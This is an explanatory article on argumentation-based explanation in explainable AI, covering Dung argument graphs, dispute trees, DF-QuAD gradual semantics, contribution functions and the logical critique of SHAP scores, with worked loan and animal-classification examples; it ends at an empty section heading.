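# Argumentation-based explanations and other methods of explaining AI

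## Argument graphs and the main families of explanation

Argumentation-based explanation is an approach in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field which seeks to give people reasons for the outputs of AI systems. It presents an output as the result of a dispute in which some arguments support the output, others attack it, and others answer the attacks. A formal rule determines which arguments are accepted. A lender using this approach would explain an approved loan by giving the arguments for approval, the objections and the replies. Other XAI methods give a score for each fact about the applicant, a short list of facts that are enough to determine the decision, or the smallest change that would have led to a refusal.

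*Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence* (Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos, 2021) traces the demand for XAI to a change in how AI systems work. Most early systems applied explicit logic, so people could follow the steps behind a decision. Systems that learn from data have since taken over, and their steps are much harder to follow. Formal argumentation belongs to the older, logical tradition, so applying it to a learned model raises the problem of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Rago's *A Little of That Human Touch* distinguishes faithfulness from whether people understand or trust an explanation, and notes that user studies are scarce.

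### Argument graphs and the grounded extension

The formal theory starts with Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung wanted a precise account of the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best".

An argument graph, in Dung's sense, consists of a set of arguments and a relation of attack between them. An argument's role depends only on what it attacks and what attacks it, not on its wording or premises. For example, let a be "the train leaves at nine, because the timetable gives that time", b "that timetable expired last month", and c "the operator extended it until spring". Here c attacks b, and b attacks a. Most people would accept c, since nobody has objected to it, then reject b and go back to believing a.

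Dung's definitions reproduce this judgement. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks any member. A set S defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its own members is admissible. An extension is a set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together under a stated rule, and the most cautious of the usual rules yields the grounded extension. To find it in a finite graph, let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends, and apply F again and again, beginning with the empty set:

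- F(∅) = {c}, because nothing attacks c.
- F({c}) = {a, c}, because c attacks b, which is the only attacker of a.
- F({a, c}) = {a, c}, so the process stops.

The grounded extension is {a, c}. In general it is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged, the least fixed point of F.

Dung's example has nearly the same structure. Two people whose countries are at war dispute who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for refusing to recognise his own, and the second replies that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then justifies his government's refusal by calling the other government terrorist, which attacks the reply. Nothing attacks this last argument, and it defends the first one, so the grounded extension contains both.

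When a graph contains a cycle, the attacks alone can fail to settle which arguments to accept. In the "Nixon diamond", one argument concludes that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, another concludes that he is not because he is a Republican, and each attacks the other. The grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are admissible sets that no larger admissible set contains. This graph has two, one for each conclusion. Whether a reasoner accepts an argument can therefore depend on the rule for accepting arguments as well as on the graph, and an explanation that omits the rule is incomplete.

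### From a graph to an explanation

Knowing that an argument belongs to an extension does not explain why it belongs. Fan and Toni (2015), in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, give the example of a traveller who chooses a student hall in London over two hotels, the John Howard and the Ritz. The choice faces two objections, "why not the John Howard?" and "why not the Ritz?", and there are three replies: the John Howard is not quiet, the Ritz has no rooms left, and neither hotel is cheap. The graph also contains the argument that London has good public transport. This argument is in the grounded extension because nothing attacks it, but it has no bearing on the choice. Fan and Toni therefore require every argument in an explanation to help defend the topic argument, meaning the argument whose acceptance or strength is to be explained. The price of the hotels is then a sufficient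 explanation by itself, since it answers both objections. The noise at the John Howard and the lack of rooms at the Ritz together form another explanation, and neither reply can be removed from it. A "verbose" explanation includes all three replies.

A set of this kind is one form of argumentation-based explanation. *Argumentative XAI*, a survey of the field by Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), describes several others. The most general is a sub-graph, a part of the argument graph that contains the topic argument and has some further property, such as being a tree whose leaves have no attackers. The whole chain is such a sub-graph.

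A dispute tree is a sub-graph laid out as a debate between two imaginary players, a proponent and an opponent. The proponent opens with the topic argument. The opponent answers each of the proponent's arguments with every argument that attacks it, and the proponent makes at most one reply to each of these attacks. The tree is admissible if the proponent replies to every attack and no argument appears on both sides. The tree for the chain has a single branch, in which the proponent puts forward a, the opponent attacks it with b, and the proponent replies with c.

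For an argument to be in the grounded extension, every line of the debate must also end, as *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) sets out. In the Nixon diamond, a proponent can keep answering the opposing argument by repeating the first one. This makes the tree admissible, but the debate never ends, so the argument stays outside the grounded extension. For dispute trees, researchers have often proved that an explanation exists, that it establishes the status of the topic argument, and that every argument in it contributes to it.

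A dialogue presents the same material as a conversation, and it can also test whether an argument is accepted. In *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, Caminada and Podlaszewski define discussion rules under which a proponent can persuade a maximally sceptical opponent of exactly the arguments in the grounded extension.

Finally, an explanation can name a change to the graph that would alter the result. Removing c from the chain, or only its attack on b, makes a unacceptable. Fan and Toni, in *On Explanations for Non-Acceptable Arguments*, explain why an argument fails by finding a smallest set of arguments, or a smallest set of attacks, whose removal would make it admissible. The explanation can depend on which kind of removal is allowed. Suppose b and c both attack a and also attack each other. If only arguments can be removed, both b and c must go. If attacks can be removed, one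 is enough: without the attack from b to a, b defends a against c.

### Supports and degrees of strength

In many decisions, some considerations support a conclusion without answering any objection, and some weigh more than others. Rago points to user studies in which people treated support as distinct from defence. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) represents both features in an argument graph with attacks, supports and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is the argument's strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. A gradual semantics is a rule that calculates each argument's final strength from the graph and its base scores.

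*Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) introduced DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free QuAD"), a widely used gradual semantics, for comparing options in fields such as engineering design. DF-QuAD removes a discontinuity in the earlier QuAD algorithm, under which an option with very strong attackers and no supporter could jump from strength 0 to a fairly high value when someone added one very weak supporter.

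It works in two steps. The first combines the strengths of all attackers into one number, vₐ, and those of all supporters into another, vₛ. Two strengths v₁ and v₂ combine as

v₁ + v₂ − v₁·v₂,

further strengths join one at a time in the same way, and an empty group counts as 0. Each new argument closes part of the remaining distance to 1, so the total can never pass 1. The second step moves the base score v₀ down or up according to the difference:

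- final strength = v₀ − v₀·(vₐ − vₛ), if vₐ ≥ vₛ;
- final strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀)·(vₛ − vₐ), if vₛ > vₐ.

Rago, Čyras and Toni prove in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that both cases reduce to 0.5 + 0.5·(vₛ − vₐ) when the base score is 0.5.

*Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that is used throughout. A system has to decide whether an animal is a zebra, a horse or a tiger, and it knows that the animal has stripes and is a herbivore. The three possible answers and the two features are all arguments, each with a base score of 0.5. Stripes and herbivore both support zebra. Herbivore supports horse, while stripes attacks it. Stripes supports tiger, while herbivore attacks it. Nothing attacks or supports the two features, so their strength stays at 0.5.

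| Class | Combined support vₛ | Combined attack vₐ | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 |
| Horse | 0.5 (herbivore) | 0.5 (stripes) | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 0.5 (stripes) | 0.5 (herbivore) | 0.5 |

The system answers "zebra". In larger graphs, the calculation starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works upwards. Rago and colleagues describe a design team choosing between automatic and manual control of a room's ventilation. Saving energy supports automatic control, and so does the claim that elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three objections attack that claim, including one that the building's target market is young professionals. With every base score at 0.5, the objections have a combined strength of 0.875 and reduce the claim's strength to 0.0625. The claim then adds almost nothing to the strength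 of automatic control, which ends up at about 0.77. Manual control, with one argument for it and one against, stays at 0.5.

These numbers depend on the semantics. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, consider an argument with a base score of 0.5, an attacker of strength 0.9 and supporters of strength 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives it a final strength of 0.19, while quadratic energy and restricted Euler-based semantics give 0.37 and 0.41. Alfano and colleagues also object to how DF-QuAD behaves at the extremes. If an argument has an attacker of strength 1 and no supporters, its final strength is 0 whatever its base score. If it has an attacker and a supporter that both have strength 1, its final strength equals its base score, however many other attackers and supporters it has.

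The animal example is not sensitive in this way. Quadratic energy, which adds strengths instead of combining them as above, gives zebra 0.75 and leaves horse and tiger at 0.5, so zebra still has the highest score. But the earlier score of 0.875 depends as much on the formula as on the animal. DF-QuAD is still in use. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) applies it, with optional weights on the attacks and supports, to decisions by large language models.

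Čyras, Kampik and Weng proposed a counterpart to dispute trees for these graphs. Their method measures how much each argument raises or lowers the strength of the topic argument, and uses the sign of that contribution to place the argument on the proponent's or the opponent's side.

### A loan rule and five other families of explanation

The other families are easiest to compare on a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant has income AND (savings OR a guarantor). Our applicant has all three, so the lender approves the loan.

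Drawing the three facts as supporters of "approve" does not capture this rule. If "approve" has a base score of 0 and each fact has a strength of 1, savings alone would raise approval to 1 under DF-QuAD, because one supporter at full strength is enough. A graph of attacks can capture the rule. Two objections, "there is no income" and "nothing backs the loan", are always present and attack "approve". Income attacks the first objection, and savings and guarantor each attack the second. The graph omits any fact the applicant lacks. For all eight combinations of the three facts, the grounded extension contains "approve" exactly when the rule approves. For an applicant with all three facts, two admissible dispute trees defend approval. Both use income against the first objection, but one uses savings against the second and the other uses the guarantor.

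Feature attributions give each input feature a signed score for its contribution to the output. The best-known method, SHAP, bases its scores on the Shapley value, a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. In the loan example, any sensible scoring ranks income above the other two facts, since approval is impossible without it. It is less obvious how to score savings and the guarantor, because the applicant needs only one of them.

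A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. The applicant's case has two sufficient reasons, income with savings and income with a guarantor. Income alone does not guarantee the output, and all three facts together are not minimal because they include one more than necessary. The proponent uses the same two sets of facts in the two dispute trees.

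Counterfactual explanations name a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The applicant would have been refused without an income. Losing the savings alone would have made no difference, but losing both the savings and the guarantor would have led to refusal. When a decision goes against someone, the useful changes are those the person can make, which researchers call recourse. For example, an applicant with only an income could look for a guarantor.

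A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate another model and used to explain it. "Approve anyone with income" is a simple surrogate for the loan rule. It agrees with the rule on seven of the eight possible combinations of facts. The exception is an applicant who has income but neither savings nor a guarantor, whom the surrogate approves and the rule rejects. A high rate of agreement therefore does not guarantee that a surrogate is faithful in the case being explained.

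Example-based explanations point to other cases. The lender might cite an earlier applicant who had income and a guarantor and got the loan, and another who had only income and did not. People find it natural to reason from precedents, but the reader has to find the rule that connects the cases.

### Where the argument graph comes from

An argument graph can explain its own conclusions well but still be a poor explanation of the system it is meant to explain. Čyras and colleagues therefore sort the literature by how the graph relates to the system. Vassiliades and colleagues, in the other 2021 survey, sort it by task and by field of application, such as medicine, law or robotics. Their arrangement helps readers find where people use argumentation, but it does not address how faithful the explanations are to the system.

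Explanations are intrinsic when the system itself decides by argumentation. Čyras and colleagues describe a film recommender that uses rules with exceptions to build arguments for and against each suggestion. It did not recommend *Hulk* to a user called Ana, because an argument against the film attacked the argument for it and nothing defeated the attacking argument. The explanation consists of those arguments, so it is faithful to how the system decided, but this holds only for systems built this way from the start.

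Post-hoc explanations concern systems that do not use argumentation. Čyras and colleagues call them complete when the argument graph represents the system fully. In a scheduling example from their survey, each argument stands for assigning one job to one machine, and the attacks encode the constraints. An inefficient schedule then corresponds to a set of arguments that contains a conflict, and the attack responsible shows how to improve the schedule, for instance by swapping two jobs between machines. In another example, *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (2014), by Schulz and Toni, explains why a statement does or does not belong to a solution of a logic program. It also proves that trees of attacks built from a stable extension (a conflict-free set that attacks everything outside itself) are special cases of dispute trees.

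Approximate post-hoc explanations use an incomplete mapping from the model to an argument graph. For example, Timmer and colleagues turn a Bayesian network, a model of the probabilistic dependencies between variables, into a graph of arguments that support one another. The graph shows how the variables bear on each other but does not reproduce the whole probabilistic model.

Čyras and colleagues admit that the boundaries are not sharp, and some methods are hybrids. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) still uses the division, but it is most useful for what it shows about the field in 2021. Of the 24 approaches in Čyras and colleagues' table, nine are intrinsic, nine complete and six approximate. The complete ones deal with logic programs, planning, scheduling, decision models, a database query system and Google's PageRank algorithm. None of them explains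 a trained classifier, the kind of system behind most of the demand for XAI. Exact translations existed mainly for systems that were already close to logic. One important exception, missing from the table, was published the same year, when Potyka showed how to read certain neural networks as QBAFs.

### The questions the survey left open

Čyras and colleagues ended with a roadmap that includes three proposals about the other families. They observed that SHAP can be seen as identifying reasons for and against an output, but called such methods argumentative only "in spirit", since SHAP involves no argument graph or semantics. They asked whether logic-based explanations, which include sufficient reasons, could be understood as explanations drawn from argument graphs. They also called for argumentation-based explanations that could serve the same purpose as counterfactuals, and suggested that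 explanations by change might be the place to start.

The two small examples give some reason for optimism. In the loan graph, the dispute trees pick out exactly the sufficient reasons, and removing the argument "income" overturns approval, matching the counterfactual. But the loan graph was written to fit a rule known in advance, and it is harder to establish whether such matches hold for whole classes of models and graphs. A link between two kinds of explanation may be an exact equivalence, in which each explanation of one kind determines one of the other. It may also be a partial translation, which holds under restrictions or loses information, or only a resemblance, in which both methods present reasons for and against.

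Even an exact equivalence would not show that the graph helps people more than the scores, the list of facts or the counterfactual. Čyras and colleagues found that researchers had studied the formal properties of argument graphs thoroughly, but the properties of explanations drawn from them much less. They expected that answering some of the open questions would require experiments with users.

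## Feature attributions as reasons for and against

Čyras and colleagues called SHAP argumentative only "in spirit", but it is easy to construct a stronger claim from three premises:

1. SHAP gives each feature of a case a signed score for its contribution to the output.
2. A positive score marks a reason for the output, and a negative score marks a reason against it.
3. Weighing reasons for and against a conclusion is argumentation.

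If all three are true, SHAP is already a method of argumentation, and an argument graph is not a new kind of explanation. The loan rule is a convenient test because it has only eight possible inputs.

### SHAP scores for the loan rule

SHAP treats features as players in a cooperative game. Every such game needs a characteristic function, which assigns a worth v(S) to each set S of players. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, set out the usual choice: v(S) is the model's average output over all inputs that agree with the case on the features in S. They assume that the features are independent and that all inputs are equally likely. With approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the applicant who has an income, savings and a guarantor gives these values:

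- If S is empty, v = 3/8 = 0.375, because the rule approves three of the eight combinations.
- If S contains only income, v = 0.75.
- If S contains savings, the guarantor or both, but not income, v = 0.5.
- If S contains income and at least one of the other two, v = 1.

A feature's SHAP score is the average change in v when the feature joins, over the six possible orders. Income adds 0.375 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.5 in the other four, so its score is 2.75/6, or about 0.458. Savings add 0.125 in the two orders where they come first, 0.25 in the one order where they come after income and before the guarantor, and nothing in the other three. Their score is 0.5/6, or about 0.083, and the guarantor has the same score by symmetry. The three scores add up to 0.625, the difference between the average output of 0.375 and this applicant's output of 1.

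The premise about signed scores is true. The premise about reasons is acceptable if a "reason" is a fact that tends to raise or lower the average output when it becomes known. The premise about weighing is weak, because argumentation involves more than adding up scores.

SHAP has no evaluation rule like that of an argument graph. The average output plus the scores always equals the model's output, because the scores come from the model's outputs. If a score is removed, the sum can be wrong. For example, if someone shows that the applicant has no savings and removes the savings score, the total falls to 0.917, but the lending rule still gives 1 because the guarantor is enough. Removing "savings" from the loan graph gives the right answer, because "approve" stays in the grounded extension.

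The list also has no attacks or defences, so it cannot show that savings and the guarantor can replace each other. A different lender could start every applicant at 0.375, add 0.458 for having an income or subtract 0.458 for lacking one, and add or subtract 0.083 each for savings and a guarantor in the same way. An applicant with all three would get an output of 1 and the same SHAP scores as before, so a reader could not tell from the scores alone which lender produced them. With this lender, losing the savings always lowers the output by 0.167. Under the original rule, an applicant with an income who loses their savings is unaffected if they have a guarantor and loses the loan if they don't.

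One could draw any SHAP list as a graph in which the average prediction is the output's base score, the positive features support the output and the negative ones attack it. But nothing in this graph attacks a feature, so no feature needs defending. SHAP therefore resembles argumentation only in the way a list of pros and cons does. To get a graph with attacks between the reasons, researchers have to derive it from the classifier by other means and check that it describes the classifier accurately.

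### Scores for the arguments in a graph

Borrowing in the other direction has gone further. A QBAF with dozens of arguments is hard to read, and someone who sees a final strength of 0.875 may want to know which arguments are responsible. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, compare functions that score each argument for its effect on the topic argument. Their study covers graphs without cycles. The main functions are:

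- Removal-based attribution is the topic argument's strength in the full graph minus its strength after the argument has gone.
- Gradient-based attribution is the rate at which the topic argument's strength changes as the argument's base score rises slightly, in other words a partial derivative.
- Shapley-based attribution treats all arguments except the topic as players and averages the change in the topic's strength when the argument joins, over all orders.

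In symbols, let n be the number of arguments other than the topic a, and let σ_B(a) be the strength of a in the graph that contains only a and the arguments in B. The Shapley-based score of an argument x is

φ(x) = Σ_B [ |B|!·(n − |B| − 1)! / n! ] · [ σ_{B∪{x}}(a) − σ_B(a) ],

where B runs over all sets of arguments that contain neither x nor a.

In the animal example, let s and h be the strengths of stripes and herbivore. Under DF-QuAD, the strength of zebra is 0.5 + 0.5·(s + h − s·h), which is 0.875 when both features have strength 0.5. The scores for stripes are as follows:

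- Removal: without stripes, zebra has strength 0.75, so the score is 0.875 − 0.75 = 0.125.
- Gradient: the derivative with respect to s is 0.5·(1 − h) = 0.25.
- Shapley: if stripes joins before herbivore, it raises zebra from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of 0.25. If it joins afterwards, it raises zebra from 0.75 to 0.875, a gain of 0.125. The average is 0.1875.

Horse and tiger are also arguments in this graph, but they have no path to zebra and score 0 on all three measures.

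| Attribution to zebra | Stripes | Herbivore | Sum | Rise in zebra's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal-based | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Gradient-based | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Shapley-based | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Only the Shapley scores add up to the rise from 0.5 to 0.875. The removal scores add up to less because the two features' effects overlap. Each feature closes part of the same gap, so removing one lowers the strength by less than that feature's share of the rise. The gradients need not match the total, since they measure the effect of a small change and not how zebra reached its present strength. To explain why one outcome beat another, Yin and colleagues use the same three functions and subtract one topic argument's scores from the other's.

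The choice of function can reverse a ranking. Kampik and colleagues apply the functions to a graph that explains a film's rating on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Acting and directing support the film, writing attacks it, and two named actors support acting. The sign of each score is the same under every function, and acting always has the highest positive score. But writing scores −0.0042 by removal, the smallest of the five scores in size, and −0.21 by gradient, the largest. Removing writing would barely change the rating, but the rating is more sensitive to small changes in writing's base score than in any of the other four.

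The film example also includes a variant called intrinsic removal, which cuts an argument off from its own attackers and supporters before measuring the effect of deleting it. This lowers the score for acting from 0.051 to 0.032, because the score no longer includes the support from the two actors.

### Why no function satisfies every principle

Kampik and colleagues state principles that one might want a contribution function to obey, and prove which functions obey them under which gradual semantics. Contribution existence requires that, whenever the topic argument's final strength differs from its base score, at least one other argument has a non-zero score. Its quantitative version requires the scores to add up to that difference, a property that game theorists call efficiency. Counterfactuality requires an argument's score to be negative if deleting the argument would strengthen the topic,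 positive if deleting it would weaken the topic, and zero if neither. Local faithfulness requires that slightly raising an argument's base score strengthens the topic if the argument's score is positive, and weakens the topic if the score is negative. Directionality requires a score of zero for any argument with no path to the topic.

The study covers five semantics. DF-QuAD and its variant, squared DF-QuAD, combine strengths in the same way. Quadratic energy and Euler-based semantics add strengths up, while Euler-based top semantics counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter.

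| Principle | Removal-based | Gradient-based | Shapley-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution existence | Quadratic energy and Euler-based only | Quadratic energy and Euler-based only | All five |
| Efficiency | None | None | All five |
| Counterfactuality | All five | None | None |
| Local faithfulness | None | All five | None |
| Directionality | All five | All five | All five |

The proof that gradients are locally faithful assumes a differentiable semantics, and Kampik and colleagues count DF-QuAD as one. But unless the base score is 0.5, DF-QuAD has no gradient where attack and support are equal, because the two halves of its formula meet at a kink there.

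A topic argument with a base score of 0.5 and two attackers of strength 1 shows the reason for the split in contribution existence. DF-QuAD reduces the topic to 0, and either attacker alone would keep it there, so both attackers have removal scores and gradients of 0. The topic has lost all its strength, but neither method attributes the loss to any argument. (Savings and the guarantor can substitute for each other in the same way under the loan rule.) The Shapley scores are −0.25 each, because each attacker causes the whole loss when it is added first. Quadratic energy adds the attacks together and reduces the topic to 0.1. Removing one attacker would raise it to 0.25, so each has a removal score of −0.15. These scores add up to −0.3, although the topic has lost 0.4.

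A non-zero score can also be too small to be useful. Kampik and colleagues consider a topic argument with a base score of 0.5 and ten supporters of strength 1 under quadratic energy. Together, the supporters raise the topic argument's strength to almost 1, and each has a Shapley-based score of about 0.05. Each supporter's removal-based score is only about 0.001, because the other nine would raise the topic argument's strength nearly as much without it.

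Another of their graphs brings counterfactuality and local faithfulness into conflict. An argument e supports three others, one of which supports the topic while the other two attack it. These three have base scores of 0, so they get all their strength from e, and the topic has a base score of 0.5. If e has a base score of x, the combined support for the topic is x and the combined attack is 2x − x². Under DF-QuAD, the topic's final strength is therefore

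0.5 − 0.5·(x − x²).

The topic's strength falls from 0.5 to 0.375 as x rises from 0 to 0.5, then returns to 0.5 as x approaches 1. At x = 0.6 the strength is 0.38. Deleting e would restore it to 0.5, so counterfactuality requires a negative score. But raising x slightly would also strengthen the topic, so local faithfulness requires a score that isn't negative, and no function can satisfy both properties.

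The graph with two full-strength attackers produces the remaining conflicts. In that graph, deleting or slightly changing either attacker has no effect, so counterfactuality and local faithfulness each require both scores to be zero, while contribution existence requires at least one to be nonzero. Under DF-QuAD, any two of these three principles therefore conflict in some graph, and no function can satisfy both in every graph. A similar result exists for feature attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements together.

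Counterfactuality is nearly the definition of removal-based attribution, and local faithfulness is nearly the definition of the gradient, so it is no surprise that each function satisfies its own principle in the table. Kampik and colleagues decline to invent a matching principle for intrinsic removal because, they argue, a principle designed for one function would be pointless. The same objection applies, to some extent, to the principles they keep. Their analysis is therefore more useful for choosing a function to suit a purpose than for ranking the functions. Removal is suited to finding out what would happen if nobody had made an argument, the gradient to deciding which argument to strengthen a little, and Shapley values to dividing up responsibility for the result.

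### Scores for attacks and for groups of arguments

Amgoud, Ben-Naim and Vesic brought Shapley values into argumentation in 2017, using them to score attacks instead of arguments. Each attack gets an intensity, and the intensities of all the attacks on an argument add up to the strength it has lost. Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, extend this to arguments further away. Their graphs have attacks but no supports or base scores, and may contain cycles. They measure the impact of one argument on another by multiplying the intensities along each path from the first to the second. A path with an odd number of attacks weakens the second argument, and a path with an even number strengthens it.

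In the timetable chain, c attacks b and b attacks a. The h-categoriser semantics gives an argument the strength 1/(1 + the total strength of its attackers), so c has strength 1, b has 1/2 and a has 1/1.5, or about 0.667. The attack on b has an intensity of 0.5 and the attack on a an intensity of 0.333. The impact of b on a is −0.333, and the impact of c on a is 0.5 × 0.333, or about 0.167. These impacts add up to −0.167, although a has lost 0.333. The intensities of the direct attacks on an argument always add up to the strength it loses, but the impacts of all the arguments on it need not.

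Al Anaissy and colleagues compare this with a revised version of a deletion measure by Delobelle and Villata. The revised measure takes the target's strength when nothing outside a set of arguments attacks that set, and subtracts the target's strength when the set is removed. For b in the chain, the result is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. This is larger in magnitude than −0.333 because it measures the damage b would do if c did not attack it.

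The two measures differ mainly on a principle called balanced impact, which requires a group's impact to equal the sum of its members' impacts. The Shapley-based measure always satisfies this principle, but the deletion measure can violate it. In one example graph, the deletion measure gives two arguments impacts of −0.174 and −0.026, but gives the pair together only −0.174. Additive scores are easier to explain, but as Al Anaissy and colleagues point out, they cannot represent accrual, where several reasons together count for more or less than their sum. The Shapley-based measure satisfies all nine of their principles under the h-categoriser and two of the other semantics in the study.

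Attributing an argument's strength to individual attacks can also expose odd behaviour in a semantics. The counting semantics compares the numbers of attackers and defenders along paths of different lengths. In one example under this semantics, an argument has two attackers, and one attack lowers its strength by 0.85 while the other raises it by 0.11. An explanation that treated every attack as a reason against its target would get the second attack wrong.

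People often want to know how much a group of arguments contributes, such as everything one speaker said. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) extends the removal, gradient and Shapley functions to sets. The removal version measures how the topic argument's strength changes when the whole set is removed. By this measure, stripes and herbivore together contribute 0.375 to zebra, although each contributes 0.125 alone. In one of the paper's graphs, two arguments each have a negative removal-based score but have a positive one as a pair.

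For the Shapley function, a group of arguments counts as one player, which reduces the computation. With n arguments besides the topic, scoring a single argument requires 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, while scoring a group of k arguments requires 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For 20 arguments and a group of ten, the number falls from 524,288 to 1,024. The number of coalitions still grows exponentially with the number of players, so grouping helps most when the arguments fall into a few natural groups.

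Naudot and colleagues illustrate this with a graph for the peer review of a scientific paper. Novelty has a Shapley-based score of 0.210 and impact has −0.163, but as a group they score 0.048. A senior reviewer who distrusts both judgements as subjective learns that together they helped the paper slightly. But grouping them hides their opposite effects, which a reader might think more important than the net effect.

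### The logical critique of SHAP scores

Even exact SHAP scores can rank a feature with no influence on a prediction above the feature with the most. Létoffé and colleagues take up this problem, which Huang and Marques-Silva raised in earlier work. It is more basic than the approximations in software tools, which are the subject of many complaints about SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues judge influence by sufficient reasons, so a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one and irrelevant otherwise.

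A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender gives applicants a risk grade. Anyone with an income gets grade 1. Among people without an income, those with savings get 0 and those without savings get 4. An applicant who has both an income and savings gets grade 1, and the income guarantees this whatever the savings are. Income is the only sufficient reason and savings are irrelevant. The characteristic function, however, gives:

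- v(∅) = (1 + 1 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1.5
- v({income}) = 1
- v({savings}) = (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5
- v({income, savings}) = 1

Income lowers the average grade by 0.5 if it is added first and raises it by 0.5 if it is added second, so its SHAP score is 0. Savings lower the average by 1 if they are added first and change nothing if they are added second, so their score is −0.5. SHAP therefore attributes the whole difference from the average to savings, which could not have changed the grade, and none of it to income, which determines the grade.

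Létoffé and colleagues reply to the critique themselves, arguing that the fault lies in the characteristic function and not in Shapley values. They propose replacements, some of which avoid all the known failures. One simple replacement assigns a set of features 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. Income then scores 1 in the grading example and savings score 0. An irrelevant feature always scores 0 with this function, because adding it never turns a set that does not guarantee the output into one that does. If it did, the enlarged set would contain a sufficient reason that includes the feature, so the feature would be relevant. For the loan rule, the new scores are 0.667 for income and 0.167 each for savings and the guarantor.

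Replacing the average grade with the probability that the output stays the same fixes the grading example, but not every case. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has an income or lacks savings. For an applicant with both an income and savings, income alone guarantees approval, yet savings still get a score of −0.125. Checking whether a set of features guarantees the output can take a lot of computation for a complex model. Létoffé and colleagues identify families of classifiers for which their scores remain practical to compute, and they suggest a change to the SHAP software that takes little extra computation and removes some of the problems.

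One defense of the original scores is that they are correct for a different question. Someone who learns only that the applicant in the grading example has savings should lower the expected grade from 1.5 to 0.5, and the negative score for savings reflects this. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as how to define a feature's absence. A method may average over the absent features independently of the present ones, average over them given the present ones, or replace them with fixed reference values. They note that the two averages agree only when the features are independent. Since Létoffé and colleagues assume independence, switching from one average to the other would not remove the failures.

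This answer keeps the arithmetic correct but gives up the common use of the scores. A rejected applicant who reads a SHAP list usually wants to know what the decision depended on, and the list in the grading example is misleading on that point. Savings received a negative score but did nothing to change the applicant's grade, which undermines the premise that a negative score marks a reason against the output. The examples show that this can happen even when the scores are calculated exactly, but not how often it happens in practice.

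### When the players are arguments

Applying Shapley values to arguments avoids part of the critique, because an absent argument is missing from the graph and nobody has to choose an average or a reference value for it. In the loan graph, if the three facts are the players, the two objections are always present, and a set of facts is worth 1 when the grounded extension contains "approve" and 0 otherwise, then income scores 0.667, and savings and the guarantor score 0.167 each. SHAP gives exactly the same scores if an absent feature means that the applicant lacks it, because the graph and the rule then agree on every set of facts. The same equivalence holds for any model and graph that agree in this way. With uniform inputs, SHAP gave income 0.458 and the other two 0.083 each, so the match depends on the reference chosen.

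Directionality gives some further protection, since an argument with no path to the topic always scores zero. But an argument can have a path and still make no difference. Kampik and colleagues also found a graph under DF-QuAD in which an argument has a Shapley-based score of +0.0021, although deleting it would strengthen the topic by 0.0109. Anyone who reads the score as the effect of removing the argument would get the direction wrong, though the amounts are small.

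The timetable chain shows the same problem without unusual numbers. If a has a base score of 0.5 and b and c have base scores of 1, then under DF-QuAD c reduces b to 0 and a stays at 0.5. Deleting b wouldn't change a's score, so b's removal score is 0, and its gradient score is also 0. But its Shapley-based score is −0.25, because b would have reduced a to 0 if it had joined before c, and c gets +0.25 for preventing this. By the standard of Létoffé and colleagues, b is irrelevant because c is enough to keep a at 0.5 whether or not b is there.

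In a dispute, though, it makes sense to mention b, since c matters only as a reply to it. The graph shows that someone raised an objection and someone else refuted it. This can't be seen from the scores, which are the same as those for horse in the animal example, where stripes gets −0.25, herbivore gets +0.25 and the strength also starts and ends at 0.5. In that example, the attack still stands, and an equally strong support balances it.

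## Deriving attacks and supports from a classifier

A trained classifier has input features, output classes and sometimes variables in between, but it contains no arguments. Explaining it with an argument graph requires deciding which of its parts count as arguments and when one attacks or supports another. The signs of SHAP scores do not reliably show which relations are attacks and which are supports. *Forging Argumentative Explanations from Causal Models* (Rago, Russo and colleagues, 2021) instead tests how the model behaves and labels a relation as an attack or support only if it passes the test.

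### Turning a property into a test

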